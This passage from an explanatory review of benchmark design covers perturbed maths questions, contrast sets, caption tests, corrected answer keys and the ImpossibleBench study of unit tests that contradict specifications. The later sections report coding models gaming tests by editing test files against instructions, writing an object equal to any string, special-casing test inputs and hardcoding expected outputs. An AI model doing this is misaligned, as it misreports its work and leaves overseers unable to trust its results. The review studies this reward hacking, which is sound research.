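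Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some questions harder by adding clauses. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. Adding a price cut to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes lowers the answer to $24, and then adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 lowers it to $18. The table shows average scores on the full sets.

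| Model | Standard | One clause added | Two clauses added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

The researchers argue that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps rose, which fits their view that models match patterns instead of reasoning. But small errors compound over several steps, even if a model always chooses the right steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes three steps without a mistake 86% of the time and six steps 74% of the time.

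### Was the drop more than chance?

Phi-3.5-mini answered 88 of the 100 seed questions correctly and averaged 82.1% on the 50 sets of variants, with a standard deviation of 3.38 points across the sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to check whether the average of the 50 scores differs from a fixed number, here 88.0. The standard error of the average is 3.38/√50 = 0.48 points, so the 5.9-point gap is about 12 standard errors, far more than chance would explain. By this test, nearly every model's average on the variants differed from its score on the seed questions.

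The test treats 88.0 as exact. It is the model's exact score on those 100 questions, but each seed question is only one possible filling of its template. With other names and numbers, the model might have scored 84 or 91. Ivanova and colleagues therefore treated both scores as samples. The standard error is 3.25 points for 88% on 100 questions and 0.54 points for 82.1% on 5,000 questions. The standard error of the difference is √(3.25² + 0.54²) = 3.3 points, so the 95% interval for the drop runs from about −0.6 to 12.4 points, which just includes zero.

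The seed questions can also be treated as a 51st set. Their score of 88.0 is 5.9 points above the average of the other 50, which is 1.7 standard deviations (5.9/3.38). A gap that large is a little unusual, but it would not be surprising in one set out of 51.

Ivanova and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which also compares two samples. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant change. They then looked for a common trend in two groups of seven models, chosen to be as unrelated as possible. The two-sided p-values were 0.047 and 0.078, which they consider weak evidence of a drop.

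However, a trend shared across models would not show why scores fell, because every model answered the same 100 seed questions. If those questions had easier numbers than the altered versions, even unrelated models would tend to do better on them.

### Fifty variants are not fifty questions

Every version of the toy question requires the same steps. A model that can't work them out will probably get all 50 wrong, and a strong model will get nearly all of them right. The 5,000 variants therefore provide much less information about how well a model solves arithmetic word problems in general than 5,000 unrelated questions would.

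A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent questions:

effective number = total / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results on two variants of the same template. With 5,000 variants, m = 50 and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 5,000/25.5, or about 196. Making another 50 variants of each template would raise it only to 198, while adding new templates would raise it far more.

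Shared templates, though, make the comparison between seed questions and their own variants more precise. Suppose that, out of 100 templates, a model always solves 75, never solves 15, and solves the other 10 half the time. Only those 10 make its seed score vary, so the standard deviation is √(10 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.6 points. Assuming the same 80% chance of success on every question gives 4 points instead. A five-point drop is about three standard deviations by the first calculation but would look like noise by the second. Ivanova and colleagues knew that their method did not account for these differences between templates and said they would have preferred to model each template separately, but the original paper did not include results by template.

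Długosz and colleagues ran the models again and had those results. They used a mixed model, a type of statistical model that estimates an overall effect while allowing groups of results to have different starting points:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bV + uₜ

Here p is the language model's chance of answering correctly, V is 0 for a seed question and 1 for a variant, and uₜ is the easiness of template t. Because uₜ accounts for differences between templates, b measures the change from seed to variant within a template. The odds ratio is eᵇ, and a value below 1 means the model has lower odds of answering a variant correctly than its seed.

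To measure the uncertainty in b, they drew 100 templates at random with replacement and refitted the model, repeating this 2,000 times. Each draw kept or dropped a template together with all 50 of its variants, so the method never treated the variants as independent.

The templates differed greatly in difficulty. For Phi-3.5-mini, the standard deviation of uₜ was 2.91, so a template one standard deviation easier than average had about 18 times the average template's odds of a correct answer.

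### What the re-analysis found

Eight of the 20 models showed significant changes, all of them drops, including Phi-3.5-mini. Its score in the new run fell from 87.0% to 79.4%, with an odds ratio of 0.33 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.79). At that ratio, a 90% chance of solving a seed question would fall to about 75% for a variant. Allowing for templates therefore gave a clearer result for this model than the two-sample test did, although the scores come from a different run.

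With 20 tests at the 5% level, about one should be significant by chance. After correcting for this, only phi-2, an older Microsoft model, still showed a significant drop. But a nonsignificant result doesn't mean a model's accuracy was unchanged. In Długosz and colleagues' results, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Something probably did lower the scores, but the cause is harder to determine.

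The new run also casts doubt on some of the original figures. The table by Mirzadeh and colleagues lists the same GSM-Symbolic average and standard deviation, 25.6 ± 3.25, for Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version, although the two scored 50% and 33% on the seed questions. The two versions of Llama-3-8B also have identical GSM-Symbolic figures. In the new run, Gemma-7B's score fell by 0.3 points instead of 24.4, and base Llama-3-8B's fell by 7.6 points instead of rising by 13.6. A copying mistake in the original table would explain this. Gemma-7B and base Llama-3-8B also account for two of the four significant results that Ivanova and colleagues calculated from the table, including the only improvement.

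Długosz and colleagues then compared the sizes of the whole numbers in the questions. The largest gap between the two distributions was 12 percentage points, meaning that for some cut-off, the share of numbers at or below it was 12 points higher in the seed questions. To measure a question's total load, they added up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The original toy question has γ = 5.1 (from 62, 31, 8 and 9), and the variant with 238 toys has γ = 7.4. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra unit of γ multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.74. At that rate, the variant's larger numbers would roughly halve the odds.

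With γ added to the mixed model, four of the eight significant drops were no longer significant. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio for variants moved from 0.33 to 0.59, so larger numbers seem to account for much of its drop. For Gemma-2B, it moved only from 0.42 to 0.49. Its drop lost significance mainly because the estimate became less certain, so number size explains little of it.

Długosz and colleagues also asked models to write a short Python program that did the arithmetic. Phi-2 fell from 60.0% on the seed questions to 39.7% on the variants when it wrote out its solutions in the usual way, but scored 63.0% and 66.6% when it wrote programs. It could evidently work out most of the steps but made mistakes in carrying them out. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the drop appeared only with the original prompt and remained after the correction for number size. The researchers suggest that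 these two models were repeating patterns from their training data, but can't rule out that the models were sensitive to the prompt's format.

The re-analysis covers only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It includes no OpenAI models and no models released after the original study. The measure of number size also doesn't account for fractions, decimals or the difficulty of each operation. Some scores differ from the original ones by more than 20 points, possibly because the developers had updated the models.

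### The authors' reply

In a revised appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions. But they reject the idea that each answer is like a weighted coin toss. They argue that someone should get a grade-school question right every time if they understand it and wrong every time if they don't, whatever names it uses. Gemma2-9B, however, gets some questions right with one set of names and wrong with another, even though the arithmetic stays the same.

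This is good evidence that the model's answers are unstable, but it doesn't show that its average accuracy fell. When words were swapped in ARC-Challenge, for example, many answers changed but accuracy hardly did. Conversely, a steady five-point drop could come entirely from larger numbers. The t-test concerned the average, so the reply doesn't settle the dispute over the drop.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that scores differed more from the seed scores when the numbers changed than when only the names changed. This fits both the large-number explanation and memorisation, because a memorised answer is still correct when only the names change. A better test would draw new numbers of about the same size as the seed values and include the seed values among the numbers that could be drawn.

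The dispute matters less for stronger models. In the original study, GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the seed questions and 94.9% on the variants, and o1-mini scored slightly higher on the variants than on the seeds. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and modified questions from GSM-Symbolic. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy was 1.3 points lower on the modified questions, and in 1.8% of the pairs it answered the original correctly but the modified version incorrectly. Writing programs did not make it more robust. This differs from phi-2's result, probably because the newer model makes few arithmetic errors that a program could prevent.

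### Separating simple edits from hard ones

A new number can also change the method a problem requires. If a problem asks about a small number, a student can try every case, but a very large number may require a general formula. Huang and colleagues made competition problems harder this way, and also by raising the degrees of polynomials and removing conditions that allowed a shortcut.

In one problem, three of ten people around a table give presentations, and the question asks for the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 ways to choose three people, 10 put them in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the harder version, the presentations have an order, and the first and third presenters must both sit next to the second, so the answer is 20/720 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. It was right in 10 of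 20 attempts.

Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote the edits, and a second annotator checked each answer. The researchers then rechecked every problem on which o1-mini's answer differed from the key. This catches many mistakes with little extra work, but it misses any wrong key that matches o1-mini's answer, and such items would raise o1-mini's score.

They also tried to measure how close each edited problem was to its original. A search by text similarity almost always found the right original among all 279, whether the edit was simple or hard, so problems with similar wording can still differ in difficulty.

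Huang and colleagues had a partial control for difficulty. Of their 279 seed problems, 164 come from the MATH benchmark's training set and 115 from its test set. If the simple edits made both groups harder by the same amount, a larger drop in accuracy on the training problems would be evidence of memorisation.

| Model | Training problems: original → simple edit | Test problems: original → simple edit |
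|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% → 7.3% | 5.2% → 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% → 35.4% | 24.3% → 26.1% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% → 61.0% | 64.3% → 63.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8% → 57.3% | 67.0% → 60.0% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% → 93.3% | 94.8% → 97.4% |

MetaMath-13B lost 25 points on the training problems but gained slightly on the test problems, a difference that is hard to explain by larger numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by similar amounts on both, so larger numbers could explain its drop. The groups are small, and seven points on the test problems is only eight answers. Still, GSM-Symbolic doesn't allow a similar comparison between training and test problems, because all its seed questions come from the test set.

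The hard edits are meant to make problems more difficult, so lower scores on them are expected. To estimate how much memorisation contributed, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors to memorisation and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. If they read 20 for each model, the 95% confidence interval for o1-mini's share is roughly 22% to 61%.

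### Templates for harder mathematics

Some researchers have recently varied the difficulty on purpose. *LPDS* (2026), short for "logic-preserving difficulty scaling", uses 100 templates each from GSM-Symbolic and two other template sets, FinChain and EngTrace. Variants of one template can differ in wording and values but require the same chain of reasoning. Comparing easier and harder variants of the same template lets researchers measure the flaw in the toy question.

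The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) applies the template method to olympiad problems, including some from the last two years of AIME. Its organisers report that their variants can systematically mislead models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini-Pro. Keeping the difficulty constant is harder at this level. The numbers in an olympiad problem are often chosen to make a particular trick work, and other numbers may require a different method. A formula for the answer may also fail outside the cases its author had in mind.

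Robustness to edits may depend more on the problem than on the model. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) reports tests of several models on edited competition problems, with labels for whether a given model stayed robust on each problem. Among four open models, the labels agreed in all 20 cases where two models had labels for the same official problem. The researchers conclude that robustness behaves as a property of the problem, but wrong answer keys could also produce this agreement. Most of the labels for competition problems also depended on one type of edit, an added premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so they provide little evidence about the effect of changing numbers.

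### GSM-Plus and its Bangla translation

GSM-Plus has one version of each question for each of its eight edits and doesn't use templates. Three of the edits change numbers: one replaces them with others of the same length, one adds digits, and one introduces fractions or decimals. The edit that adds digits deliberately makes the arithmetic harder, for example by turning Janet's 16 eggs into 1,600.

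The GSM-Plus annotators first had to pass a test of 24 items. At least three of them checked a tenth of the variations and agreed on 90.02% of those. People scored 96.77% on the seed questions and 98.75% on the edited ones, so the edits apparently did not make the questions harder for humans. Li and colleagues report that most models handled new numbers and wording fairly well. The models did worse with added operations, distractors and missing information, so a model's overall drop on GSM-Plus is a poor measure of its sensitivity to changed numbers.

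GPT-4 scored 87.36% on its own drafts and 85.58% after people had corrected them. Li and colleagues take the small gap as a sign that GPT-4 had little advantage on questions it had written. But GPT-4 had also drafted the answers, so part of the gap may come from mistakes it made in the answer key and repeated when tested.

Errors and loose definitions can spread when other researchers build on a derived set. For *GSM-Plus-BN*, Paul, Karim and colleagues (2026) used a program to translate the GSM-Plus questions into Bangla, and six people corrected the results. The paper states that all eight edits preserve the seed question's correct answer, but its own example contradicts this. In the example, Rubel chews 4 pieces of gum a day, a pack holds 15, and the question is how many packs he needs for 30 days.

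| Edit | What changes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (seed question) | – | 8 packs |
| New numbers | 5 a day, 20 in a pack, 25 days | 7 packs |
| More digits | 40 a day, 150 in a pack, 300 days | 80 packs |
| Fractions and decimals | 2/5 of ten a day, 1.5 times ten in a pack | 8 packs |
| Added operation | 3 more a day after day 20 | 10 packs |
| Reversed question | 8 packs; how long will they last? | 30 days |
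| Rewording | Wording only | 8 packs |
| Distractor | 1/5 of the gum is strawberry | 8 packs |
| Missing information | Daily amount unknown | None |

Only three of the eight edits preserve the answer. The dataset has separate columns for the seed answer and the new answer, so its scores may still be right. But a researcher who trusted the definition and marked every item against the seed answer would use the wrong key for the other five edits. This mistake is easy to make because Li and colleagues use the same terms for both kinds of edit.

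The fraction edit shows another kind of drift. Paul and colleagues describe it as writing values in equivalent or related forms. It leaves the quantities in the gum question unchanged, but in the original GSM-Plus it replaced Janet's three eggs with "1/4". A faithful translation of that question would keep its two possible readings.

Translation can also make a question clearer. In one English item, Dave has 48 chips and eats 14, and a seagull eats "half of Dave's chips". If that means half of the remaining 34, Dave has 1⅔ chips after the later steps. The Bangla version says that the seagull ate half as many chips as Dave had eaten, so he ends up with 5. Paul and colleagues say the shared edits allow a direct comparison of models in the two languages, but on an item like this one, a difference in scores could come from the wording instead of the language.

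## Edits meant to change the answer

Rewording attacks sometimes change the correct answer by accident, but some researchers change it deliberately, so that a model that overlooks the edit and gives the old answer is wrong. If the edit doesn't change the correct answer, the new answer key is wrong.

### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues edited items from ten datasets in this way. In most cases, the people who wrote the edits had also built the dataset. The team was concerned that a model can do well on an ordinary test by using clues unrelated to the task. In the sentence-pair benchmark SNLI, for example, the word "cat" almost never appears in a pair whose second sentence follows from the first. A small edit leaves most such clues in place but changes the answer.

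A contrast set is a group of slightly edited versions of one seed item, usually with different answers from the original. A model is consistent on the set if it gets the seed item and every edited version right. With one edit per item,

consistency = (1/n) Σ 1[M(xᵢ) = yᵢ and M(T(xᵢ)) = y′ᵢ]

The task in one of the datasets is to say which of two events happened first. A seed sentence reads "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", so she was picked before she followed the progression. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order. A model that ignores this word gives the same answer both times, so it gets the seed item right and the edited one wrong, and it scores zero for consistency. If the edit had changed "once" to "after", the old answer would still be correct, and the same model would get full marks.

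The table shows results for five of the datasets, each with a model that was at or near the state of the art in 2020.

| Dataset and task | Seed items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP: questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
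| MATRES: which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |

The largest drop was 25.7 points, on DROP. Some of the DROP edits added a step of reasoning, which could have made the questions harder. But the model scored 67.5 on those and 47.3 on edits that changed the order of events, so the extra steps don't explain most of the drop. Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on four of the datasets, and nobody answered items they had written. Their scores fell by between 0.4 points (IMDb) and 6.8 points (Quoref, a reading test), while the models' scores on those two datasets fell by 9.6 and 15.1. They did not report human scores for DROP.

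Consistency can also show what kind of mistake a model makes. The share of pairs with at least one right answer is the seed accuracy plus the edited accuracy minus the consistency. For IMDb that is 93.8 + 84.2 − 77.8 = 100.2%. The total exceeds 100%, perhaps because the seed score covers a different selection of reviews. The model therefore got at least one review right in almost every pair. If every edit reversed the label, it must have given both reviews the same label in nearly all the pairs it failed.

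Consistency scores for different datasets are not comparable, because set sizes vary and larger sets are harder to get entirely right. Guessing between two labels gives 25% for a pair but 12.5% for a set of three, about the average size in NLVR2. A model can also score well while being too sensitive to edits. If it switched between two labels after every edit, however trivial, it would do well on contrast sets and badly on rewordings that keep the answer the same, so a thorough test needs both.

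Most edits took an expert one to three minutes, although those for a grammar task took about 15. Gardner and colleagues advised against automating the edits, because a program that can reliably change an item's answer usually must already be able to do the task. Language models can now do many of these tasks, and researchers often use them to write the edits.

### Edits that leave the answer unchanged

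*FaithformBench* contains 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning, each paired with a corrupted version that GPT-5.2 wrote. It tests systems that translate English into Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. The translation of a false step should also be false. Otherwise, someone who used Lean to check a model's reasoning could approve a faulty argument.

The original steps come from solutions that people had marked as error-free. A correct step might be "if a > b and b > c, then a > c", and a corrupted version might conclude that c > a. Each system translates both versions, and a second program tries to prove or disprove the translations. If it proves the translation of a corrupted step, the benchmark counts this as a "silent correction" by the translator.

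This reasoning fails if the corrupted step is still true, because a faithful translation would then be provable and the system would lose marks for it. Three language models judged the corruptions and found, on average, that 2.2%, or about 280 steps, had failed. The researchers removed every corruption judged to have failed and recomputed their main measure, a lower bound on the share of all steps that a system translates unfaithfully. On a scale from 0 to 1, no system's result on any of the four source datasets changed by more than 0.01.

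Such a small change is expected, because corrupted steps make up half of the items and the failures therefore amount to only 1.1% of the total. The failures have twice the effect on the rate of silent correction, which covers only the corrupted half, so a perfect translator would appear to correct 2.2% of those steps. That hardly matters for the specialised translators, which had high rates, but it could change the order of two nearly perfect systems.

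The researchers also made a version with fixed rules, such as changing the last number in a step or swapping an operator. These rules can turn "17 is odd" into "13 is odd", which is also true. On the three harder datasets, the share of corrupted steps for which Goedel, a specialised translator, produced provable translations was 9 to 11 points higher with the rules than with GPT-5.2's edits. The researchers suggest that a strong system notices and corrects the cruder errors more easily. But edits that left a step true would also raise this share, so the comparison also needs the rate at which the rules fail to make a step false.

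### Edits that give the answer away

An edit can change the answer as intended and still spoil the item if the result looks edited. Some tests of image understanding show a model a photograph and two captions, the original and an edited version that no longer fits. In three of these benchmarks, programs wrote the wrong captions by replacing, swapping or shuffling words. One was "The grass is eating the horse", which a reader can reject without seeing the photograph.

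Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, tested two "blind" models on these benchmarks without showing them the images. One rated captions for plausibility and the other for grammar, and each chose the caption it rated higher. On nine of ten tasks, a blind model beat all 17 versions of CLIP, a widely used type of model that matches images with text.

They then built a replacement in three stages.

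1. ChatGPT rewrote true captions as false ones, with instructions to keep them sensible and grammatical.
2. People checked the new captions against the images and removed any that were still true. Changing "a man and a child" to "a man and a girl", for example, doesn't make a caption false if the child is a girl.
3. A program calculated how much higher each blind model rated the true caption than the false one. It then discarded pairs until every combination of two gaps was as common as its mirror image.

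Suppose the true caption scored about 0.3 higher for plausibility and 0.1 higher for grammar in 80 pairs, and lower by the same amounts in 20 pairs. The program would keep 20 pairs of each kind, so choosing the higher-rated caption would be right only half the time. The finished set has 7,512 items. Both blind models score about 50% on it, and people score at least 97% on every type of edit.

A popular training method, which teaches CLIP to reject edited captions, also looked less effective on the new test. Training on captions with swapped words raised accuracy on such captions from 68.8% to 94.5% in a test built with the old rules, but only from 70.8% to 76.2% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions. Most of the improvement on the older test seems to have come from learning to recognise the clumsy captions the rules produced.

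However, the blind models score 50% because of the filter, so their score isn't evidence that the captions contain no other clues. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledged that they had removed only two kinds of clue. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) tried other blind models on the same items in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*.

| Model | Captions with an added object | Average over seven types of edit |
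|---|---|---|
| Grammar model used in the filter | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| Related model, trained on paraphrases | 88.5% | 67.8% |
| Related model, trained on duplicate questions | 96.6% | 68.5% |
| Flan-T5-XL, a general language model | 97.2% | 79.5% |
| Caption-writing model, without the image | 97.8% | 82.4% |
| CLIP, with the image | 77.2% | 72.9% |

One clue was length, since adding an object to a caption makes it longer. Language models tend to give longer texts a lower total probability, so one of them got 92.0% of these items right just by choosing the more probable caption. When the researchers divided the log probability by the number of tokens (words or word fragments), accuracy fell to 16.3%. The caption-writing model also had the advantage of extra training on COCO, the dataset that supplied SugarCrepe's true captions, so it could learn how COCO's annotators write.

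These results show that a model can get a high score without looking at the image, though not that CLIP uses the same clues. Filtering with more blind models might help, although the related models' scores suggest that another model could always find clues the filter missed. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking true and false captions from the same source and asking models to match several captions with several images.

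*BiVLC* (2024) adds images that match SugarCrepe's false captions, so each caption is right for one image and wrong for the other. A blind model that always picks the same caption gets one of the two images wrong, so it would score zero if a point required both answers, as in a contrast set. But the new images can introduce clues of their own. Udandarao and colleagues found that computer-generated images in other benchmarks were easy to tell from real ones. A model could use such a difference to match the natural-sounding caption to the natural-looking image.

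### Unit tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) keeps the questions unchanged but deliberately makes the answer key wrong. In a coding benchmark, the question is a written specification, and the key is a set of unit tests, short programs that run the submitted code and check its output. Correct code fails any test that contradicts the specification, so the ideal score is zero, and the researchers count every pass as cheating.

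Each task has two altered versions. The one-off version changes one expected output. In one task, the code must count the numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range 10 to 20 and k = 3, those numbers are 12 and 18, so the correct answer is 2, but the altered test expects 3. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds another that expects a different output for the same input.

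Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations for two benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran each altered test on the known correct repair and on the unrepaired code, and kept it only if both failed. If the correct repair passed, there was no contradiction, and if the unrepaired code passed, a model could succeed by doing nothing. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. The researchers did not check the LiveCodeBench alterations this way because that benchmark has no standard solutions. The final sets contain 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, each in both versions.

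Models could read and edit the test files in the SWE-bench tasks and submit up to ten times. They were told not to modify the tests and to stop if they found a flawed one. The table shows how often GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed.

| Benchmark and version | Instructions | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser | 66% |
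| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict, with a way to report the problem and quit | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Looser | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict | 1% |

Some of the passes are hard to excuse. In one task, a test required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrote an object that counts as equal to any string, and noted in a comment that this was to satisfy the tests. Other programs checked for a particular test input or counted how many times the test had called them. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the test files instead.

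### Innocent explanations for a pass

A pass may not involve cheating if the altered test is compatible with the specification. Checking that the known repair fails doesn't rule this out, because a different correct repair might pass. One example that Zhong and colleagues print has this problem. The task is to correct an error message so that it names a missing attribute, "random_attr", instead of the property that tried to use it, "prop". The conflicting test requires the message to match both names. But the testing tool only checks that each name appears somewhere in the message, so an accurate message that mentioned both would pass.

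Simple equality checks are safer, since a function that should return 2 can't also return 3. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that 86 of the 103 LiveCodeBench problems have tests that use only such checks.

An altered test file could also be broken, for example because it doesn't compile. It would then fail with both the known repair and the unrepaired code, so the researchers' check would keep it. They would then count a model as cheating if it fixed the file to run it.

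A model might also treat the tests as part of the specification. The SWE-bench instructions encouraged this with the tip "Look at the failing tests to understand what behavior is expected". In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace some outdated settings, but the altered test required an outdated setting to take priority. The model wrote code that did this and said this preserved compatibility with older software. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

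Correcting a faulty test is a separate case. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed an incorrect check and left a comment explaining why it was wrong. This broke an explicit rule, but the model did not disguise a bad solution as a good one. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) calls such corrections "arguably desirable behavior". Zhong and colleagues also ran a version in which they restored the test files before scoring, so that editing them could not raise the score. This sharply reduced the pass rate of Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests.

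Chance explains very few of the passes. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, pass rates fell almost to zero, and most of the remaining passes seemed to come from code written to handle unexpected cases. But hiding the tests also kept them from misleading the model, so misunderstanding could still explain some of the original passes.

### Later tests of the same behaviour

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* made misunderstanding less likely by telling its agents not to modify or bypass tests and not to write special code for test inputs. *The Troy Moment* (2026) also uses impossible tasks, but looks at whether an agent stops, asks for help, reinterprets the rule or takes the forbidden shortcut. This is more informative than a pass rate, which is the same for an agent that reports the problem and one that tries to cheat and fails.

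Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) provide some evidence in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to. When they trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, its pass rate on the altered LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%.

Most of the 154 LiveCodeBench problems that Gabor and colleagues studied were solvable, but nine had tests that were already faulty or rejected some correct answers. GPT-5 wrote the expected outputs directly into its code on four of the nine, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so on three. In a similar setup with ImpossibleBench's altered LiveCodeBench tests, the two models cheated about 0% and 5% of the time, respectively. The researchers suggest that models are more likely to copy an expected output if it is a valid alternative than if it is wrong. With only nine problems, the 95% interval for GPT-5's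 44% runs from about 14% to 79%, but even the lower end is well above zero. A low cheating rate on deliberately impossible tasks may therefore underestimate how often a model games ordinary faulty ones.

*SpecBench* (2026) uses no impossible tasks. It gives models one set of tests and keeps back another that checks whether the same features work in combination, as the specification requires. It measures cheating as the score on the visible tests minus the score on the hidden ones, but this gap can also include honest mistakes. In Gabor and colleagues' experiments, 14 programs passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and four of these were genuine attempts that were too slow or had missed an unusual case.

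## Correcting or replacing the answer key

Some derived sets keep every question and change only the answers. Most correct mistakes in the original answer key. Others replace the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the other answers", which then becomes the right choice.

### How one wrong answer spreads

One GSM8K question begins with ten stalls of 20 cows each, then has Mr Sylas divide 40 new cows among "the twenty stalls". *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives it as an example of a logical contradiction. Rewording the question, adding a distractor or turning it into a template would leave the contradiction in place. The program that checked the GSM-Symbolic templates could not have caught a wrong answer to an original question, because it tested whether each formula reproduced that answer.

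If 5% of the seed answers are wrong, about 5% of the items in a derived set that keeps those answers will be invalid, even if every edit is perfect. Making more variants of each question doesn't lower that share. Inherited errors reduce both the seed score and the derived score, so they partly cancel in the difference between the two, but they still limit how high a good model can score.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) traced errors that later benchmarks had copied unchanged from their source datasets. Item response theory uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each item's properties. An item is suspicious if strong models miss it more often than weak ones do. Of the items Land's method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

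A derived set doesn't have to inherit every error from its source benchmark. *VeRA* (2026) rewrites seed questions and tests models on the new versions. It reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed 28 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, but only 10 of the rewritten ones. Rewriting may have removed contradictions and wrong answers, although the models would also miss fewer questions if the new ones were easier.

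Label errors can also become more common in derived test sets. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) studied six test sets that reuse the categories of ImageNet, a benchmark in which models choose one of 1,000 labels for a photograph. For images on which two dissimilar models agreed, they measured how often the label contradicted both. The rate was 1.7 to 5.8 times higher in the derived sets than in ImageNet, which they took as a sign that derived sets inherit and amplify errors. But they used their own corrected labels for ImageNet and the existing labels for the derived sets, so the ratio doesn't show that the derived sets are worse than ImageNet was before correction. Some of the derived sets also contain deliberately difficult images, on which two models are more likely to make the same mistake.

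### Four ways of checking a key

The table compares four attempts to correct well-known benchmarks. The first row covers only the ImageNet part of a study of ten datasets.

| Set | Items reviewed | Reviewers | Model answers shown? | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2021 study | 5,440 that an algorithm flagged | Five crowdworkers per image | Yes, one beside the original label | 1,488 with no single agreed label |
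| ImageNet ReaL, 2020 | 24,889 on which the models did not all agree with the label | Five crowdworkers per task | Yes, among up to eight candidates | 3,163 with no accepted label |
| MMLU-Redux, 2024 | 5,700 chosen at random | 14 experts | Not part of the protocol | Faulty items, when re-scoring models |
| GSM8K sample, 2025 | Those of 300 that at least one model got wrong | The researchers | Yes | 26 poorly written questions |

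Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten datasets of images, text and sound. Their algorithm flagged labels to which a model gave a low probability. Crowdworkers then chose the original label, the model's label, both or neither. On average, 51% of the flagged items were errors.

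Correcting the ImageNet labels left the ranking of 34 models largely unchanged. On the 1,428 images for which workers agreed on a different label, however, the correction nearly reversed the order. NASNet fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes.

Some of that reversal follows from the scoring, because each of these images has an old label and a different new one, so an answer that matches the old label can't match the new one. The way the images were selected also favours models that resemble ResNet-50, which itself rose to second place. A ResNet-50 model suggested the corrections, and an image joined this group only if the workers accepted the suggested correction.

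In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) allowed an image to have several correct labels. Six models proposed labels, and crowdworkers judged whether each label described something in the image. A model's answer counts as correct if it matches any accepted label. A one-point improvement on the old labels corresponded to about 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models evaluated, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half.

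The rest of the improvement seems to have come from learning the old labellers' habits. Photographs of a desktop computer usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that chose at random among the correct labels would match the old "desktop computer" label 29.9% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71.1% of the time.

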